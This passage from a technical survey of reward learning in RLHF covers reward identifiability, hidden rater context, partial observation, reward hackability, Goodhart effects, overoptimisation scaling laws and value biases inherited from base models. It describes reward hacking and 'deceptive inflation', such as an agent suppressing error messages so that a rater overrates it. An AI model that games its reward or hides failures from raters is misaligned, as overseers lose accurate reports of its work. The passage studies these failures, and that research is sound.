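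The difference appears when the policy can't answer a question correctly. Suppose the base policy gives a short, wrong answer 95% of the time and a long, wrong one 5% of the time, and β is 0.5. The accuracy reward gives both answers 0 and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The length reward gives the long answer 2, which multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55, and raises its probability to 74%, even though it is as wrong as the short one.

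The inductive bias determines which weights the reward model learns. In this simple model, if both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at a = b = 1, which raises the share of long, wrong answers to 28%. Now suppose the network's internal state encodes length three times as strongly as accuracy. Each step of gradient descent then changes the weight on length three times as much, and that weight multiplies a signal three times as large, so length accounts for nine times as much of the gap as accuracy does. With the same choices from raters, the effective weights become a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, and the share of long, wrong answers rises to 66%.

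Comparing short, correct answers with long, wrong ones would reveal a − b and resolve the ambiguity, so the ambiguity is complete only if the data contain no such pairs. In principle, a few of these pairs among many confounded ones would identify the weights, much as moving a few coins was enough to redirect the CoinRun agent. However, a reward model trained for one pass may not use them fully. Collecting the right pairs also requires someone to suspect length in advance. Length is easy to suspect because researchers have often measured a length bias in reward models, but a response has many other features that may correlate with quality.

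Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally. If people use a reward in situations very different from those in which the algorithm learned it, the learned reward will depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise treats reward differences as identified only for the kinds of responses that raters compared.

### Values and mistakes

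Even a complete set of comparisons doesn't establish why raters preferred the answers they chose. A rater who prefers a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one may value length, or may value accuracy and have missed the error. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that mistakes are random and less common when the difference in reward between two answers is large, so it treats any consistent preference as something the rater values.

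Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an algorithm could not learn both people's values and their errors just by choosing the simplest explanation that fits their behaviour. They divide a person into a reward R and a planner p, which contains all of the person's biases and turns the reward into behaviour, a policy π = p(R). Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce π.

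Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and that the programming language is "reasonable", meaning it can express a few basic operations briefly. They derive two results from these assumptions.

- Some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any that fit. One is a person who wants nothing and merely follows π. Another is a person whose only goal at each moment is to do what π prescribes. A short program can build either from any explanation that fits, by working out π and wrapping it in a trivial planner or reward.
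- The opposite values are about as simple as the true ones. Define a reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so someone who wants R behaves exactly like someone who wants the reverse and systematically gets it wrong. The reversal adds only a few symbols to the program.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer values from behaviour.

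One reply is that a reasonable explanation can be very complex, because human behaviour is complex, and still be the shortest way to specify π. The absurd explanations contain π, so they would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. Another reply is that the argument would also apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity works well. A physicist could explain everything that has ever happened with an empty initial state and laws that list each event. Defenders of the result can answer that physicists mainly want to predict events, whereas all the explanations here predict the person's behaviour perfectly and differ only in what they count as a value.

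The replies weaken the conjecture more than they weaken the result about reversed values, because simplicity favours the true values over the reversed ones by a few symbols at most, and a different programming language could cancel that advantage. An extra assumption would rule out the reversed values, for example that people usually get more of what they want than they would if they tried to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. However, other strange explanations may survive each new assumption.

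Besides simplicity, RLHF relies on what the network learned in pretraining. That training included a lot of text in which people discuss mistakes, so the network may represent accuracy as something people value and a missed error as something they regret. This could lead the reward model to favor accuracy over length where the comparisons fit both equally well. It helps less where raters consistently choose the longer, wrong answer, because the loss then pushes the reward model to score that answer higher, whatever the network represents about human error.

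### Raters who differ in ways the model cannot see

More data from the same source may only make a misleading answer more precise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A few need that information to see how they can afford college.

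Each comparison records which response a rater preferred, but not how much it mattered to them. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about a grant and 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 units on average, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Borda count is also a voting rule that voters can manipulate, so raters may be able to get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. They also prove that when hidden context affects the comparisons, no algorithm can always recover each response's average value, or even rank the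 responses correctly by it, from unlimited comparisons.

Even with hidden context, the learned reward ranks responses by their average value if the differences between raters amount to reasonably well-behaved noise with the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition because raters disagree far more about one response than about the rest.

In other cases, no scores can reproduce the group's preferences. Suppose three raters rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scoring function can put A above B, B above C and C above A, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed internal representation can expose more of these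 conflicts. The added detail reduces the error from missing real differences in quality, but increases the error from conflicting preferences because the reward model now distinguishes responses it would otherwise treat as the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, in which the reward model learns a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and they did not label the pairs by criterion for the reward model. One version of their method still detected the mixture, attributing 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the combined data, compared with 11% on the helpfulness data alone and 23% on the harmlessness data alone.

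They then collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of their method, which ranked responses by the low end of the range, did so for 13.4%, but was slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness (66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model). When the same version ranked responses by their average scores, it preferred the harmful response for 32.1% of the prompts, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. Ranking cautiously is a choice about how to treat disagreement, and it could penalise information that a minority badly needs.

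### Raters who see only part of the work

Even when raters all want the same thing, a reward model trained on their choices can be wrong if they don't see everything the policy did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start with the favourable case, in which raters see complete episodes and choose noisily according to total reward. Unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every possible episode up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

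Raters who see only part of an episode have to judge it by what they believe happened, so ordinary RLHF learns how good the episode looks to them. In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the agent may not have tried to install it or may have hidden a failure. If the rater doesn't suspect a hidden failure strongly enough, hiding errors earns the highest learned reward.

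Lang and colleagues define two faults a policy can have compared with the policy that earns the most true reward. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate the policy more on average, and it looks better to them. In overjustification, raters underestimate the policy less on average, but it earns less true reward. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, and that the policy with the most true reward does not also look as good as possible to raters. They prove that, under these assumptions, any policy that does look as good as possible to raters but does not earn the most true reward must have at least one of the two faults.

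In the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, compares this to a child told to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, while carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it, when they are trying to watch television, is overjustification. The mathematical definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. A policy can learn such behaviour by trial and error because it earns more approval.

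Lang and colleagues prove that modeling what raters can see sometimes helps determine the reward. But even if an algorithm knows exactly what raters believe after each observation, their choices determine only the average value of the episodes that look the same, weighted by how likely the raters think each one is. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater considers the two cases equally likely. A rater who values both cases at 5 would make the same choices as one who values suppressing messages at 10 and leaving them visible at 0. A policy trained on the second set of values would learn to suppress them.

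In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF always learned a suboptimal policy. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the data left the reward ambiguous. The same ambiguity caused the method to fail in the fourth test. Applying the method to real raters would also require knowing their beliefs, which vary from person to person. The simulated raters were otherwise free of biases such as favouring answers they already agreed with.

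### A guarantee, and what it demands

In January 2026, Li, Yi and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They bound how far a policy trained on n prompts falls short of the best policy on all prompts, as measured by the true reward minus the KL penalty. Under their conditions, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts roughly halve it. The rate doesn't depend directly on the number of features that describe a response, which matters because language models use thousands.

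The proof treats the true reward as a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Its central condition is feature coverage, because training reveals a feature's effect only if the feature varies among the responses to the training prompts. For any prompt and response, Li and colleagues split the list of features into a part that this variation covers and a remainder, which must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. If there are enough training prompts and they cover every direction of variation, training can recover the true weights exactly.

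The length example fails this test when accuracy and length always rise together. Suppose a response's features are (accuracy, length) and the training responses are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they vary only along the direction (1, 1). A long, wrong answer is (0, 1), which is the sum of (0.5, 0.5), a part the training responses cover, and a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5). Adding more prompts doesn't shrink this remainder if accuracy and length still rise together.

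Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. In the proof, any response that the base policy might write counts towards coverage, even if it is extremely rare. But the constant in the bound grows as the variation in the least varied covered direction shrinks. If that variation is a thousand times smaller and nothing else changes, the same guarantee requires about a million times as many prompts. With stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one prompt at a time, the rate for realistic training also requires n⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 prompts, though training may do well long before the proof can guarantee it. The experiments that agree with the predicted rates are simulations with 24 and 32 features.

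Li and colleagues assume that training has access to the true reward of each response, whereas RLHF has to learn a reward from comparisons. Their n counts prompts rather than human judgements, so the theorem concerns whether good behaviour on the training prompts carries over to new ones. It does not address hidden context, partial observation or the confusion of people's values with their mistakes. Its setting is closer to RLVR with a reliable checker, where the score can be the true reward, than to training a chatbot on people's preferences. Li and colleagues warn that ignoring errors in the assumed form of the reward could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors in safety-critical uses.

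## When optimising an imperfect reward helps and when it harms

Optimising a learned reward that is wrong in places can still improve the policy. If the base policy's better responses tend to get higher scores, light training raises the true reward, because the true reward initially changes at a rate proportional to its covariance with the learned reward. But that covariance is calculated over the base policy's responses. Further training moves the policy towards other responses, where the two rewards may no longer rise together.

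### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that are safe however hard anyone optimises them. They call a proxy hackable if some switch from one policy to another would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because any set of rooms it ranks above another is worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth twice as much. A proxy can also be hackable if it ignores differences in the rooms' value. Assigning 1 to every room is safe if the rooms are worth 1,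 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 on average, while one that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0. Their true rewards are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if policies can choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

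A policy's average reward is the sum of each outcome's reward weighted by how often that outcome occurs. Policies with equal average reward therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces in the space of possible behaviour. If two rewards rank policies differently, their surfaces cross at an angle, and where they cross there is always some change in behaviour that raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward does not prevent this, because behaviour can still vary in every direction among them.

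The previous section gave two rewards that rank a refusal, a plain answer and a polished answer in the same order. The first scores them 0, 1 and 1.1, and the second scores them 0, 0.1 and 1.1. A policy that always gives the plain answer averages 1 under the first reward and 0.1 under the second. A policy that refuses half the time and gives the polished answer the other half averages 0.55 under both. The plain-answer policy is therefore better under the first reward and worse under the second, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still be hackable.

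If there are only finitely many policies to choose from, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided that the policies don't all vary along a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this last condition to the original theorem. The result offers little reassurance about language models, because training can adjust their probabilities continuously.

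Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks only policies that training would never produce, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a test closer to practice. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy had. Whether optimising a proxy leads to hacking in this sense depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes and how far training goes.

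### Features the proxy leaves out

One way a reward can be imperfect is by leaving out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a content recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, so the four cannot all be high at once. The paper models this by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy reward because the other two are harder to measure.

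Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. Shifting attention towards the measured pair, revenue and engagement, at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four equal 5. Shifting further still raises the proxy but lowers the total. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, and the total is then 14.1.

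The loss in this example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which it is not. For any level of utility one cares to name, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below it. This requires that:

- more of each attribute is always better, and all of them draw on the same limited resources;
- changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, as sufficiently diminishing returns would ensure;
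- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough;
- the optimiser continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Starting from the acceptable state with the highest proxy reward, the optimiser can slightly reduce an attribute that the proxy omits, without lowering the proxy reward, and use the freed resources to increase one that it measures. The resulting state has a higher proxy reward than any acceptable state, so the proxy's maximum lies outside the acceptable states.

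Some of these conditions fit a chatbot better than others. Limited response length forces trade-offs, since words used to sound impressive leave less room for caveats. But a reward model takes the whole response as input, so it will probably score a quality inaccurately more often than leave it out entirely, and the damage from one bad answer is limited. An unmeasured quantity can fall much further when an agent acts in the world for days.

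Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. In the first, the optimiser keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, so a suitably designed proxy rises only when utility does. In the second, people regularly update the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. The KL penalty loosely resembles the first remedy, because staying close to the base policy tends to leave unmeasured qualities as they were. However, it penalises changes in probability regardless of how they affect the things people care about.

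### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine whether the KL penalty can make up for a flawed reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the learned reward as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. What happens depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the base policy's responses. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with many financial returns. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

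Suppose the base policy writes a response whose error exceeds t with probability p. Construct a new policy that writes such responses with probability q = 10/t and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This raises the average error by about 10 or more, because the policy gains at least t in a fraction 10/t of cases. The price is

KL = q · log(q / p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

The table shows this price for a heavy tail, where p = 1/t³, and a light one, where p = e^(−t).

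| Threshold t | New probability q | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the gain in reward stays at 10 or more while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The same holds for any number larger than 10, so a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence. With the light tail, the KL divergence never falls much below 10.

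If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy that barely differs from the base policy cannot have a much higher average value. The policy in the last row would show a large improvement in measured reward while being almost identical to the base policy in 99,999 of every 100,000 responses. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart because the whole benefit of training is lost. The policy is not necessarily worse than the base policy, unless the rare responses are dangerous.

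The result is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the value. The optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the second factor makes responses with large errors more likely but doesn't change the distribution of V. True value therefore rises as much as it would if the reward had no error, and if V has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β shrinks.

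For example, let the value V and the error X be normally distributed with variances 1 and 4. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's average reward is 50 higher than the base policy's, of which 10 is value and 40 is error. The increase in reward is five times the increase in value, but value still rises, and a smaller β would raise it further.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random-token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

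They also searched for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The highest-scoring one was about 1.9 above the average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would require 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is reassuring, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the experiment measured the whole reward because nobody can observe the error separately.

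Even if the tails are light, independence probably fails in practice, as Kwa and colleagues caution. Without it, optimisation can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality V is normal with variance 1, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes errors with variance 4 on mediocre ones, where V lies between −1 and 1. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the selected responses will be mediocre ones with large errors, because such errors are much more common than responses good enough to earn the same scores.

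They also caution that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked. It does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, and it may protect too little when errors are light-tailed but depend on the response's value. Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting how high the reward can go, and a program that gives a reward of 0 or 1, as in RLVR, does this automatically. But a limit can introduce its own errors. For example, a trading agent whose reward is cut off at some level has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a moderate one.

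### Mistaking a means for an end

An error can also do great harm without being rare or large. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an environment with three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

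Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best possible policy is to always try to move, which completes a round trip in 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. The worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there forever, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the learned reward is right about everything except the instrumental goal, to which it gives 5. Under this reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step, while round trips earn 105 every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. Maximising the learned reward therefore produces the worst possible policy. The same would happen if the learned reward gave the instrumental goal only 1, a hundredth of the terminal goal's score.

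Marklund and colleagues describe this error as confusing reward with value, where a state's value is the reward an agent can expect from that point on, relative to the average. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. They prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture of 97% reward and 3% value leads to the worst policy.

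Human feedback can easily produce such a mixture. A rater who compares two short clips of a game will probably prefer the one that ends next to the treasure, even if the player collects nothing in either clip. Standard reward learning assumes that the choice reflects only the reward within each clip, so it treats being near the treasure as rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues show that if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

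Something similar happened when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder to reach a key, but the agent stayed on the top rung. Finishing the level would have ended the game, while staying on the ladder kept earning reward. Marklund and colleagues expect problems when an agent can rarely return to states with high reward but can easily return to states with high value and poor reward. They imagine an AI therapist that rewards itself for each small step a patient takes, so it repeats the easy exercises and never finishes the treatment.

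Ordinary chatbot training mostly avoids this trap because the reward model scores only finished responses, so there is no intermediate state in which to linger. The danger is greater for agents rewarded for individual steps of a long task. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy describes a possible remedy that assumes raters judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state it ends in, and learns both quantities from their choices.

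### The overoptimisation curve

The theorems describe what can happen under stated conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimising an imperfect reward in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

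The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Broadly, a measures how much the first steps of optimisation help, and b measures how quickly the benefit declines. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-N gives the highest gold score when N is about 150, and when N is about 24 million the result is no better than a single response from the base policy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

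Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although reward models of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the base policy. Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

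Gao and colleagues suggest that different kinds of error explain the two constants. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, some of the optimisation selects for noise, as in the normal example above. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but this kind of error cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, such as answers of extreme length. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, because the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They think the fall in Gao's experiments is due to errors that depend on a response's true value.

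The gold standard was itself a model of people's choices, so these curves measure only the gap between two reward models. They leave out any gap between the gold scores and what people want.

### The curve in newer and larger models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. There is still little evidence about how policy size affects overoptimisation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews this evidence, citing Gao's comparison of two policy sizes and a result that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimised less than one with 1 billion under these direct methods.

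*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) derived four possible patterns for methods that, like best-of-N, select among responses without retraining the policy: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which pattern occurs depends on the conditions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a rise and then a fall as inevitable for this broad class of methods, but it can be inevitable only under particular conditions on the error in the reward. A constant error, for example, can never make best-of-N worse.

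In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards are normally distributed. The largest possible gain then grows in proportion to

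√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL budget, the distance that the policy may move from the base policy. Moving further than log M justifies gains nothing, and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more data helps, but slowly: raising M from 600 to 300,000, as they did, increases √log M by only 40%.

The peaks followed this pattern closely, with or without noise in the comparisons, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest proxy. These experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of the base policy's responses instead of training a policy, so they show how far a learned reward can be trusted when the optimiser is nearly ideal and stays within the responses the base policy already produces.

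In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their graders were language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared pairs of stories. Some graders reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The gold standard was a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict votes on Reddit.

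The shape of the curve depended on the grader. With graders that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. With a grader that reasoned first, the largest policy had the highest peak but also declined soonest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at about step 460. This may be compatible with Gao's finding that policy size hardly matters, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak by distance from the base policy, and a larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

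The graders that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, yet they produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One of them trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than it did after further training, when it was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy on a fixed set is evidently a poor guide to how well a grader judges stories optimised to score highly with it. But the two kinds of grader also differed in how they were trained, and the gold judge was itself a model that answered immediately, which may have favoured the immediate graders. When Raychev and colleagues asked another language model to compare the resulting stories, it preferred those from policies trained with the immediate graders in only 42 of 80 cases.

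In their experiments, weakening the regularisation by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, on a scale based on wins and losses, as in chess. The policies with a large β had probably not moved far enough to reach the top of the curve. A strong penalty can therefore also do harm, by preventing improvements that the reward model could have supported.

### What the theorems assume about the optimiser

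Unhackability depends only on whether any pair of policies is misranked, and a training run may never come near either policy in such a pair. The theorem about omitted features applies to an optimiser that runs to completion, and in the recommender example outcomes improve before they get worse. The three-state example assumes that the agent maximises the learned reward exactly, with no penalty for moving away from a base policy.

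The theorem about heavy tails likewise proves that exploitative policies exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues write that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow large, and that true value might then grow too. In the second row of the table, the base policy writes a response with the required error once in a billion attempts. A run that samples a million responses from it has about a 0.1% chance of including one, so training would almost certainly have no such response to reinforce. The policy would need to reach the error through a series of intermediate responses, each scoring higher than the last.

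The favourable theorem, which covers light-tailed, independent errors, also assumes that training reaches the best policy for each β. True value grows without limit only if training does so, and a run that falls short may gain much less.

Stronger optimisers should come closer to what the theorems describe, whether that helps or harms. The measured curves, by contrast, describe only the optimisers that produced them. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

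## What reward models learn besides human preferences

The theorems about overoptimisation take the error in a learned reward as given, but experiments on working reward models have identified some of these errors and their sources. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it favours some answers before it has trained on any comparisons. Training on comparisons then adds more errors, because features such as length often correlate with quality and are easier to learn.

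### Love and freedom

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of response pairs, so they find only the errors that someone thought to include. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead used exhaustive token search, which scores and ranks every possible one-token answer to a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This requires scoring about 128,000 answers for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2.

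Researchers compared how ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard, scored individual tokens. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Across all ten, base model alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers controlled for leaderboard position, so the evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models was still weak.

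In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used psychologists' lists of words for agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The two families differed by about two-fifths of a standard deviation (effect size 0.40 to 0.43).

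The pattern reversed on questions about the worst thing, which suggests that the reward models weren't just scoring some words highly whatever the question. They may have done so with words for authority, loyalty and sanctity, where the two families differed in the same direction on both kinds of question. The contrast between agency and communion is also a matter of degree. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

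The language models underneath had the same leanings. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words a higher rank by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, and the reverse held for communion words, both in the purely pretrained versions and in the versions tuned to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also turned the difference between two language models into a reward. The closed-form solution for RLHF allows this, because it can treat any two models as the start and end of a training run whose reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. To stop tokens that neither model would write from dominating the result, they weighted it:

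score(y) = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is Gemma's probability for token y and q is Llama's. Out of about 85,500 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, just above a piece of formatting code. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

### How much preference data it takes

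Published reward models differ in more than their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used the same roughly 77,000 comparisons and the same settings for both, and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four snapshots, and levelled off about a third of the way through training, but never closed. Training on the comparisons moved the models closer together, as the Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based one came to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

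With another dataset, the researchers varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. The gap was smaller with more data, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. This is slightly at odds with the first result, where the gap stopped closing after about 50,000 comparisons, at 16 per step. The reason may be that engineers usually lower the learning rate during a run, so later comparisons change the weights less, regardless of their content.

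One exception was a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one and did not move closer to the others during training. After 100,000 comparisons it still differed clearly from both. A large gap also remained between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method adds a term to the loss that preserves the network's ability to generate text. The term may also preserve the network's leanings, but nobody has isolated its effect.

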